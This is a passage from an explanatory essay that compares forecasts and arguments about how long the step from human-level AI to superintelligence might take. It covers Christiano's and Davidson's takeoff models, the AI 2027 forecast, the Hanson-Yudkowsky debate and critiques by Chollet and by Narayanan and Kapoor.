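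He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so once one reaches human level, a better version should follow. Copying a human brain in software is an exception, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. He also described how the thesis could fail, with a 10% gain leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

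The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. For 49 generations to fit into a week, each would have to design, build and check its successor in under three and a half hours. Each would have about a week if the whole process took a year, and about two and a half months if it took ten years. Chalmers separately assumed that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains, but he didn't estimate these times.

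### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow as fast as an intelligence explosion requires. Even steady exponential growth is often too slow, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most models therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth has ended early before. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

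He argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument by saying that people who judge AI by past cases choose different cases, such as the history of computer chips, the invention of farming or failed prophecies of a new world, and reach different conclusions. That is a fair criticism of confident forecasts based on precedent, but the evidence for growth within days is still missing.

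Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He sees no reason why AI should be exempt, since the difficulty lies in the problem and replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it.

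But chips kept improving at a nearly steady rate during those decades because companies raised their research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty. Under Bostrom's ratio, intelligence can likewise grow quickly while recalcitrance rises, provided that effort rises faster. AIs that do research and can copy themselves might increase that effort a great deal.

How much the objection matters also depends on how far superintelligence is beyond human-level AI. Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is disputing claims about machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. The surveys define superintelligence as machines vastly better or vastly cheaper than humans at every profession, which may require a much smaller advance. But his point about bottlenecks applies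 even to a short step. If superintelligence took just one more training run, and that run lasted a month, it couldn't arrive within a week of human-level AI.

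## The case for one to a few years

On this view AI improves gradually, but each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the transition takes years rather than the decades past experience would suggest. In the best-known model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Superintelligence would then follow within about a year. Several published figures include time before human-level AI exists, so the gap they imply between human-level AI and superintelligence is shorter, often less than a year.

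### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018), then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output so that people could check for one using ordinary statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two.

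An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore require the whole world to grow about twice as fast as China did during its boom. AI Impacts compared his test with Bostrom's categories, in which much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate.

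This table gives invented growth rates for two worlds that both reach a doubling in year 8.

| Invented year | Growth in world A | Growth in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 26% | 5% |
| 6 | 38% | 6% |
| 7 | 60% | 10% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Takeoff is slow in world A because output more than doubles between the start of year 3 and the end of year 6. It is fast in world B, where output grows by only 27% in the four years before it doubles. Even in world A, though, the economy would go from normal growth to doubling every year in about the time it takes to plan and build a railway.

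Christiano expected world A because people usually manage a slightly worse version of a thing before they manage the thing itself. Before there is AI that can double the economy in a year, there should be AI that can raise growth to, say, 50%. He thought the gap between those two was likely to be years rather than months or decades. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world already, while people who expect a fast takeoff think something will keep the weaker systems from being very useful.

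Christiano also responded to Yudkowsky's comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so it left easy improvements in that ability unused until our ancestors' circumstances changed. AI developers try to make every generation of systems useful, so they should leave fewer such improvements for one lucky project to find. This seems a good argument against a sudden jump in general usefulness, though developers can still overlook improvements for years.

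Yudkowsky replied that statements like Christiano's are often true but unhelpful. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago. A nearly critical pile did exist before the critical one, but only an hour before, and it changed nothing. Whether AI resembles the reactor depends on how much a slightly worse system is worth. Language models have so far fit Christiano's picture better, since companies sold them to hundreds of millions of people long before any model could do most jobs. But world economic growth has stayed close to its usual rate.

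Economic output may be a poor way to detect a takeoff. According to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI could improve gradually yet have no major effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in making a product and people must do the rest, the people limit output. Once AI can do the last tenth, output could jump. AI progress in World B could therefore have been smooth.

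The test can also fail if superintelligence comes soon after the first really useful systems, because a system has to be in wide use for years before it can double the economy. In a later online discussion, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who went on to lead the *AI 2027* scenario, put it at 30%. Kokotajlo's lower figure doesn't mean he expected more abrupt progress in the laboratory.

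Christiano's argument is about the years leading up to very powerful AI. Someone could accept all of it and still think that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take a month in a world already growing by 50% a year.

### Davidson's model

In a report published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to estimate the speed of takeoff from its causes. His takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do 100%. He called AI at that point AGI, which is close to HLMI without the physical work. His takeoff therefore ends roughly where the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence begins.

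Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing the gap between two levels of AI capability by the speed at which AI would cross it. He measured the gap in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used to train a system with the quality of its algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Nobody can observe this number in advance, so he relied on indirect evidence, such as how unevenly AI systems master different tasks and how ability varies with brain size. He allowed for a gap many times larger or smaller.

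The speed depends on how fast companies raise their spending on training, how fast chips improve, how fast algorithms improve, and how much AI itself contributes to the work on chips and algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while people do the research. A gap of 10,000 then takes four years. If AI help raises growth to twentyfold in the second year and fiftyfold in the third, the gap takes only three, since 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000. (These yearly rates are invented, but Davidson's best-guess simulation also came out at about three years.)

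As the example shows, his answer is moderate because AI helps most near the end, when little of the distance is left. Even a dramatic speed-up then can't shorten the early part much. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the same explanation. Early systems speed up research a little and near-human ones do the vast majority of it, so the first stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the last ones take much less.

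Davidson didn't treat three years as a firm prediction. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these rough probabilities for how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%.

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

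He warned that the numbers were still changing and not robust, especially the first. They leave about a 20% chance that the transition takes more than a decade.

Davidson's estimate depends heavily on where the measurement starts. He expected AI to take over AI research before it took over the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would be doing more than 20% of the research, and progress would already have sped up. When he measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year fell from about 25% to about 10%.

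Davidson made a separate estimate for the step after AGI, which Alexander reports as significantly superhuman AI within a year. By then many copies of the AGI could be doing the research, and their number would keep growing as the software improved. This is the estimate that bears on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and it implies a much faster transition than the surveys' median of a 10% chance within two years. It also has less support than the three-year figure, because the 10,000-fold estimate at least gives a distance to AGI, whereas there is no agreed distance from AGI to "significantly superhuman" AI.

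Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded the model and ran the simulations for Davidson. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone replace his guesses with their own and see how the results change. This is an advantage over a bare opinion, although changing the inputs can't show whether the model has left something out. A reviewer, Trent Kannegieter, gave five arguments for later median dates than Davidson's, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them. But later dates need not mean a longer interval, because an obstacle that delays AGI may be gone by the time AGI exists.

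### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. There he and his colleagues examined what happens once AI has automated AI research, the part that the 2023 model had covered most briefly.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and technology, or chip production. Only the software loop avoids waiting for manufacturers. A loop through chip production could be very powerful and still take years to complete one cycle.

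Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, therefore considers software alone. They compared the past rate of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, to judge whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI did the work. If it would speed up, the next question is how far software could improve before the gains ran out.

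Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would happen in one. A year's worth of progress is what the field recently achieved in a year from better software and more computing power together, although in a software intelligence explosion all of it would have to come from software.

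Three inputs drive these figures.

| Input | What it stands for | Range Davidson and Houlden used |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research | How much software efficiency rises for each doubling of research input | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits | How much better software can get before it is about as good as it can be | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace |

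They drew values from these ranges many times, ran the model for each draw, and counted how often the result exceeded three years or ten years. The ranges are judgments based on limited evidence. To estimate the distance to the limits, for instance, they looked at human learning, because a person becomes an expert with far less computation than it takes to train a leading AI system. This comparison shows that better learning methods are possible in principle, but not whether researchers could find them in a year or how much better than a brain the best method would be.

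Much of the range for returns lies below 1, where progress slows over time. Three years' progress can still fit into one because of the initial speed-up. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and suddenly improves eight times as fast, total progress becomes at least four times as fast, and three years' worth takes at most nine months, even without further acceleration. The 60% is therefore a more modest claim than it may sound. It also depends heavily on the size of the initial speed-up, for which there was no direct evidence because nobody had automated AI research.

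To estimate the gap from these probabilities, we also need to know how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence. If that progress would take three years at the recent pace, Davidson and Houlden's figures make a gap of less than a year somewhat more likely than not. If it would take ten years, the chance is about one in five. An end point like Chalmers's, as far above people as people are above mice, might require much more progress than that. The figures also start from the automation of AI research. If human-level AI in every field comes later, part of the acceleration will already have happened, and the remaining gap could be shorter.

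### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a separate takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland divided the takeoff by four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the thinking in AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at that work, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the version where the companies keep racing, AI reaches the milestones in March, August, November and December 2027.

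For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI help or more computing power. They then estimated how many times faster the research would go with the AI available by then, and divided the first estimate by the second to get how long crossing the gap would take.

| Gap | Human-only research time | Speed-up at the start and end | Length at the starting speed | Length if the speed-up rises steadily |
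|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 9 months | 3½ months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months | 2 months |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic on their inputs. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of research, the length of a gap is

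human-only years × (1/starting speed-up − 1/final speed-up) / ln(final speed-up/starting speed-up)

For the first gap, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years, or about five months. The three gaps add up to a little over ten months, close to the nine months in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of about a year for the whole transition, with wide uncertainty.

Human-level AI comes somewhere after the superhuman AI researcher, which need not be good at law or medicine. Superintelligence follows that researcher by five to six months on this arithmetic and by four months in the story. *AI 2027* therefore forecasts a year only if we count from the coding milestone. Its forecast for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence is nearly as short as the forecasts of weeks or months, but it assumes that research that would take humans almost 120 years is still needed and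 that AI does it very quickly.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the speed-ups. Suppose the need to run experiments limited research to 25 times the speed people could manage alone. The last two gaps contain 114 years of human-only work, which would take more than four and a half years at that speed. A reader who accepted every other number in the table but replaced the 250 and the 2,000 with 25 would get a gap about ten times as long.

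The larger numbers are hard to justify. A speed-up of 2,000 means that a day's work replaces more than five years of human research. AI could write programs and read results at that rate, but training a large model takes time however good the researchers are. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from each. That is surely right up to a point, but nobody knows whether the gain is limited to a factor of three or three hundred. The 95-year estimate also can't be checked, because it is an estimate of how long people would take to do something that may be too hard for them.

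The most detailed published criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He mainly criticized the companion forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, which used similar estimates of gaps and speed-ups. He argued that the curves in that forecast had little support in theory or data, and that its complexity made it look better founded than it was. The takeoff forecast had no comparable curve to fit, so his criticism of the curves doesn't apply to it directly. But his complaint about weak evidence applies more strongly, because there were no past data on any of the gaps in the takeoff forecast.

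In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single one, the AI Futures Model. In this model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the project's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, improvements in AI speed up further AI research. The model accounts for the computing power needed for experiments at every stage, so more or better AI researchers can't speed up research without limit. Its date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because the project assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

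Its milestones are more useful for measuring the interval. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is now reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This definition quantifies "greatly exceeds", which the surveys left each respondent to interpret. The step from TED-AI to superintelligence is about as close as any forecast comes to the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

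The length of that step depends mainly on research taste. If AI with better taste can build AI with still better taste faster than new ideas become hard to find, superintelligence can follow within months, even without more computers. Otherwise, progress requires more computing power, and the step can take many years. The AI Futures Project's simulations included both outcomes, so the model is better evidence for a wide range of intervals than for the one-year interval that made *AI 2027* famous.

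### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less".

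This definition mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. An acceleration that fitted four years of progress into six months and then stopped would qualify, even if the resulting AI were still worse than people at many jobs. Superintelligence comes up later, as a possible consequence. The official summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says only that we "might rapidly obtain" superintelligent systems.

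Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They say a software-driven explosion could follow, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they give no probability. In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first attributed to them a prediction the paper doesn't make, that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an explosion. Later in the article, Olson correctly reported that they consider this far from certain.

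The case rests on how many researchers AI could add. Once AI reaches expert level at research, and if it costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that automated workforce would then grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

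Millions of researchers would make progress less than a thousand times as fast as thousands do, because they would duplicate work and use up the easier ideas. Chan and colleagues summarise this effect with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up after full automation, and they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

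If the pace rose by the same percentage each month, the first eighteen months would contain nearly six years of progress at today's rate. If more of the rise came near the end, as it does when each doubling is faster than the last, they would contain about four. So if superintelligence were four to six years away at today's pace, it would arrive about eighteen months after AI had taken over all AI research. That is within the range of one to a few years, and it depends on fairly favourable assumptions.

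Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions leave out limits on computing power and tasks that resist automation. They report that the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. For tasks that resist automation, they rely on a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome this obstacle. There is no evidence yet on which tasks will be hard to automate.

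Unlike the other obstacles, the need for data would slow progress in some subjects more than in others. AI can quickly test a change to a program, but in biology it might have to wait for slow and costly experiments. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are far beyond people in mathematics and computing but less advanced elsewhere. Superintelligence in virtually all domains would then take longer than the acceleration in AI research suggests. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility and say it would give society more time.

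The paper's many distinguished authors shouldn't be counted as separate estimates, because Davidson and Eth are among them and the calculation of the tenfold pace uses the same measure of returns as the Forethought papers. The paper mainly shows that senior researchers, including some at the companies that would have to carry out the automation, find the reasoning sound enough to put their names to. That is evidence against the view that only outsiders take it seriously. The authors who work for AI companies have the interests that come with those jobs, but the paper calls for outside auditors and limits on the speed of development, which are unlikely to please investors.

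Training time may be the best reason to expect a gap of years rather than weeks. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, but they have no direct evidence of how much this would slow an explosion. If superintelligence were four generations of models beyond human-level AI, and each generation needed a new three-month run, the runs alone would take a year, however fast the researchers thought. Developers might shorten this time by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by finding methods that need much less training, but they would first have to test each new method on a model.

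## The case for decades, or for no distinct jump

Some people who doubt that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI expect it to come after a long gap, because ability depends on accumulated knowledge, equipment and experiments that nobody can hurry much. Others think superintelligence is not a well-defined milestone, or that it hardly matters how suddenly it comes. The best argument for a long gap is that in professions that deal with the physical world, becoming far better than people takes trials and machinery as well as thought. That argument supports a gap of several years better than one of several decades.

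### Hanson and the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from many tools and pieces of knowledge, which different people found at different times. He thought a project with a clever new design would still need the others, and would get them fastest by trading. He considered it largely unrealistic for a small group to do everything for itself, and titled one of his chapters in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume "Dreams of Autarky".

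Suppose a project does 2% of the world's AI research, and a discovery makes its researchers ten times as productive. It then does 20 units of work for every 98 that everyone else does. If it relied only on its own results, it would learn about a fifth as much as the rest of the world together, and it would need a nearly fiftyfold advantage to keep pace. This calculation slightly understates the project's position, because the project can read what others publish and keep its own results secret. The largest AI companies probably also do much more than 2% of the work.

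Hanson was arguing against one project pulling away, and he didn't expect decades of slow progress after human-level AI. He pointed out that farming societies doubled their output about every thousand years and industrial ones about every fifteen. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three months or so, and he thought software copies of human brains could cause it.

An economist writing at Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places. But the economist was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. The warning is fair, though observation is of limited use in predicting a machine that nobody has built.

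Yudkowsky replied to Hanson by pointing to the evolution of the human brain. Our ancestors didn't trade brain improvements with other apes, and one species ended up far ahead of the rest. He thought a few insights into general reasoning might put one AI project similarly far ahead, and that it could then acquire the world's tools and knowledge by reading and buying.

Each of them later claimed support from deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human knowledge of Go strategy and had a simpler design than its predecessor. Hanson replied that simple, general tools have long done superhuman work on narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more such tool is little evidence about a machine that can do everything. At the end of 2016 he had also predicted that the deep learning boom would end in disappointment, as earlier AI booms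 had, but so far it hasn't. By 2021 Yudkowsky was claiming that events had moved even further from Hanson's position than he himself had expected.

Language models fit parts of both views. A single general method produced them, without the hand-built stores of facts that Hanson thought promising in 2008. But they got most of their ability from text that millions of people wrote, and no company has kept a long lead. In May 2026, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that adversaries, especially other states, can match the best systems within months.

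The close race between companies doesn't settle how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, because the race's importance depends on the answer. A lead of a few months matters little if superintelligence takes another five years. If it takes three weeks, the leading company would reach superintelligence before its rivals reached human-level AI.

### Chollet: intelligence needs surroundings

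François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind solves problems only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Very intelligent people don't take over the world or solve its great problems, so he concluded that something other than intelligence must be holding us back. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he makes the same point about gifted people whose circumstances never let them achieve much.

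His other argument is about science, which he considers the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of scientists and the money they spent grew exponentially.

In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but he says improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

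Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute he founded. He objected that many of its arguments would also prove that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it doesn't follow that people can't reach the Moon. He also repeated his point that human intelligence spans a narrow range, so Einstein's limits are a poor guide to a machine's.

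He answered the claim that all intelligence is specialised with the example of a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time. A program built for that coin predicts it best from the start. A simple program that learns a coin's bias from its tosses does nearly as well after a couple of hundred of them, and it works on other coins too. A general program can therefore give up very little accuracy on a particular task. Chollet is right that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but this doesn't show that it needs a lot, or that getting it would take thirty years rather than three days.

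He also mentioned a chess game that Garry Kasparov played online against thousands of people, who discussed each move with the help of four strong players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly, so a single superior mind could outdo a whole civilisation of ordinary ones. But the game also raises a problem for another argument for a short gap. If thousands of extra players added so little, thousands of copies of a human-level AI might add little too, unless they can work together much better than people do.

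Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human institutions and the need to teach every new generation from scratch, whereas a machine could copy what it had learned. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but still had to wait for their computers, might speed up AI progress by a factor of 50.

A fiftyfold speedup would turn thirty years of work into about seven months, while a fivefold speedup would turn it into six years. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the factor of fifty, and MIRI presented his reply only as a test of Chollet's arguments. The reply seriously weakens Chollet's claim of "impossibility", but gives much less support to the idea that the gap would be short.

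Chollet now puts the point differently, describing intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a recent post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In his view, a mind converts experience into skill, and there is a limit to how efficiently it can do so. Getting closer to that limit is like making a ball rounder, and after a while nobody can tell the difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong.

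There may well be such a limit, but what it implies for the gap depends on how far below it people are, and we can't learn that from the comparison with a ball. The limit also wouldn't restrict how fast a mind runs, how many copies of it exist or what they cost. Chollet's view therefore rules out at most one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, the mind of much higher quality, and a vastly cheaper machine would still meet AI Impacts' definition.

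He co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue human-level AI, but he thinks present systems have some way to go. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports his claim that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end, and notes that the number of working radiologists is still rising. Both points are evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, not about what would follow it.

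### Methods, products and use

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades. In a set of slides with the same title, based on that work, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

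*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also applies the argument to self-improving AI. It says self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems. An AI that redesigned itself would still need access to a hospital's records and permission to practise medicine.

How much of this delay falls between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on how the two are defined. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies the stages to law, and the table adds what the interval would include if it were defined by professions.

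| Stage | Example from law | Part of the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A model that can reason about legal texts | Yes |
| Product | A research tool that finds the right cases and doesn't invent any | Mostly, because the machine has to be able to do the actual work |
| Early use | Lawyers try the tool and learn its faults | Only if the tool can't become good enough without this |
| Adaptation | Firms, courts and insurers change how they work | No |

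Grace and colleagues define HLMI without regard to adoption. Someone could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take forty years to spread through the professions, and also expect machines vastly better than every professional to exist two years after HLMI, while most people still use human lawyers.

The exception in the third row could be important. Self-driving cars took decades to get from demonstrations to ordinary service, largely because roads present so many rare situations. Prospect describes both these cars and hospital software for predicting sepsis, which failed when doctors used it. In both cases the developers learned what was wrong only from real use. If most professions are like this, slow adoption also slows the machines' improvement, and some of the forty years becomes part of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

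Economists' favourite precedent is electricity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories gained most from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around many small motors. In Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*, the economist Diane Coyle makes the general point that new technology rarely raises living standards at once. The economist Paul Krugman accepts the electrical example but wants equal weight for two others: productivity grew very fast after the Second World War without radically new technology, and the boom that came from computers in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. These examples provide no standard delay to apply to AI. The forty-year delay with electricity was also the time it took to rebuild factories around motors that already worked, which makes it a good precedent for how long superhuman machines would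 take to spread but a poor one for how long they would take to invent.

In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says self-improving AI would also be adopted slowly. He points out that hardly any ChatGPT users had tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, nearly a year after these models came out. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. One change to the product removed a delay that had looked like human habit. AI that is good at designing products might remove many such delays, though it couldn't do much about those that come from laws or hospital budgets.

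A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor would answer, also correctly, that nobody has shown why AI should be different in the later stages.

### What a superhuman surgeon would need

Surgery is a useful test because it involves so much besides thinking.

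| Part of the work | Could better software alone make it far superhuman? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans and planning the operation | Mostly | Hospital records to learn from |
| Deciding which patients to operate on | Partly | Years of follow-up, where old records can't settle the matter |
| Cutting and stitching | No | Robots, factories to make them, and practice on real tissue |
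| Dealing with rare emergencies | Partly | Many real cases, or very good simulators |
| Learning which technique lets patients live longest | No | As many years as the comparison covers |

The delay in the last row is the hardest to shorten. Surgeons who want to know whether a new technique improves survival after five years have to wait five years. Suppose a robot surgeon needs three generations to become vastly better than people, and each takes two years to build and five years to assess. The whole process would take 21 years. If engineers could judge each generation by complications in the first month after surgery, it would take a little over six years.

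The development of Moderna's covid vaccine shows how little time faster thinking can save. In January 2020 the company settled the vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people. An infinitely fast designer would have saved only two days. But vaccines had usually taken many years, so money and urgency had already removed most of the time that people thought was unavoidable, and the eleven months that remained were far short of decades.

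Similar delays affect AI itself. A new chip factory takes years to build, and making a chip in one typically takes a few months. If superintelligence needed two new generations of factories, it couldn't come within two years of human-level AI, however clever the machines were. But if it needed only better software on existing chips, these delays wouldn't apply.

The length of the interval also depends on where it starts. Under Grace and colleagues' strict definition of HLMI, machines already outdo surgeons when the interval begins, so the robots would have been built and most of the practice done before then. Machines would still have to go from better to vastly better, or merely to vastly cheaper, and mass production might achieve that in a few years. Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, most professions are enough at both the start and the end, so surgery might not count at all. The physical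 argument supports an estimate of decades only if the interval starts with a machine that thinks like a person but has no hands, and superintelligence requires superhuman skill in everything.

### LeCun and the wrong path

In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks today's language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He believes a machine needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan, and that text alone doesn't provide enough information to build one.

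If he is right, human-level AI will not arrive until somebody finds a different method. That delays the start of the interval but does not by itself change its length. The delay could even shorten the interval, because the hardware overhang that Bostrom described would be larger by then.

LeCun has also said for years that human-level AI won't be an event, because no one will find a single secret that makes machines intelligent. He expects the necessary abilities to come one after another. This opinion does concern the interval, and it is close to Hanson's. Someone who thinks language models are the right path could also hold it.

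### Doubts about the question

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They think human ability lies largely in our mastery of tools, and that AI is one of those tools. When AI improves, the people who use it become more capable too, so the level a machine must exceed to be superintelligent keeps rising.

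They also predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections are partly a matter of luck, so a good team with simple software may already forecast them nearly as well as anyone could. The LessWrong reply disputes both predictions. Even if they hold, a machine could equal people at these two activities while being far ahead in most professions.

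The moving comparison is a difficulty, but we can resolve it by defining the comparison group as people who have no AI to help them, or as people in a particular year. Metaculus did the latter when it chose the tasks that people could do in 2021. The question then has an answer, though Narayanan and Kapoor might not find it interesting.

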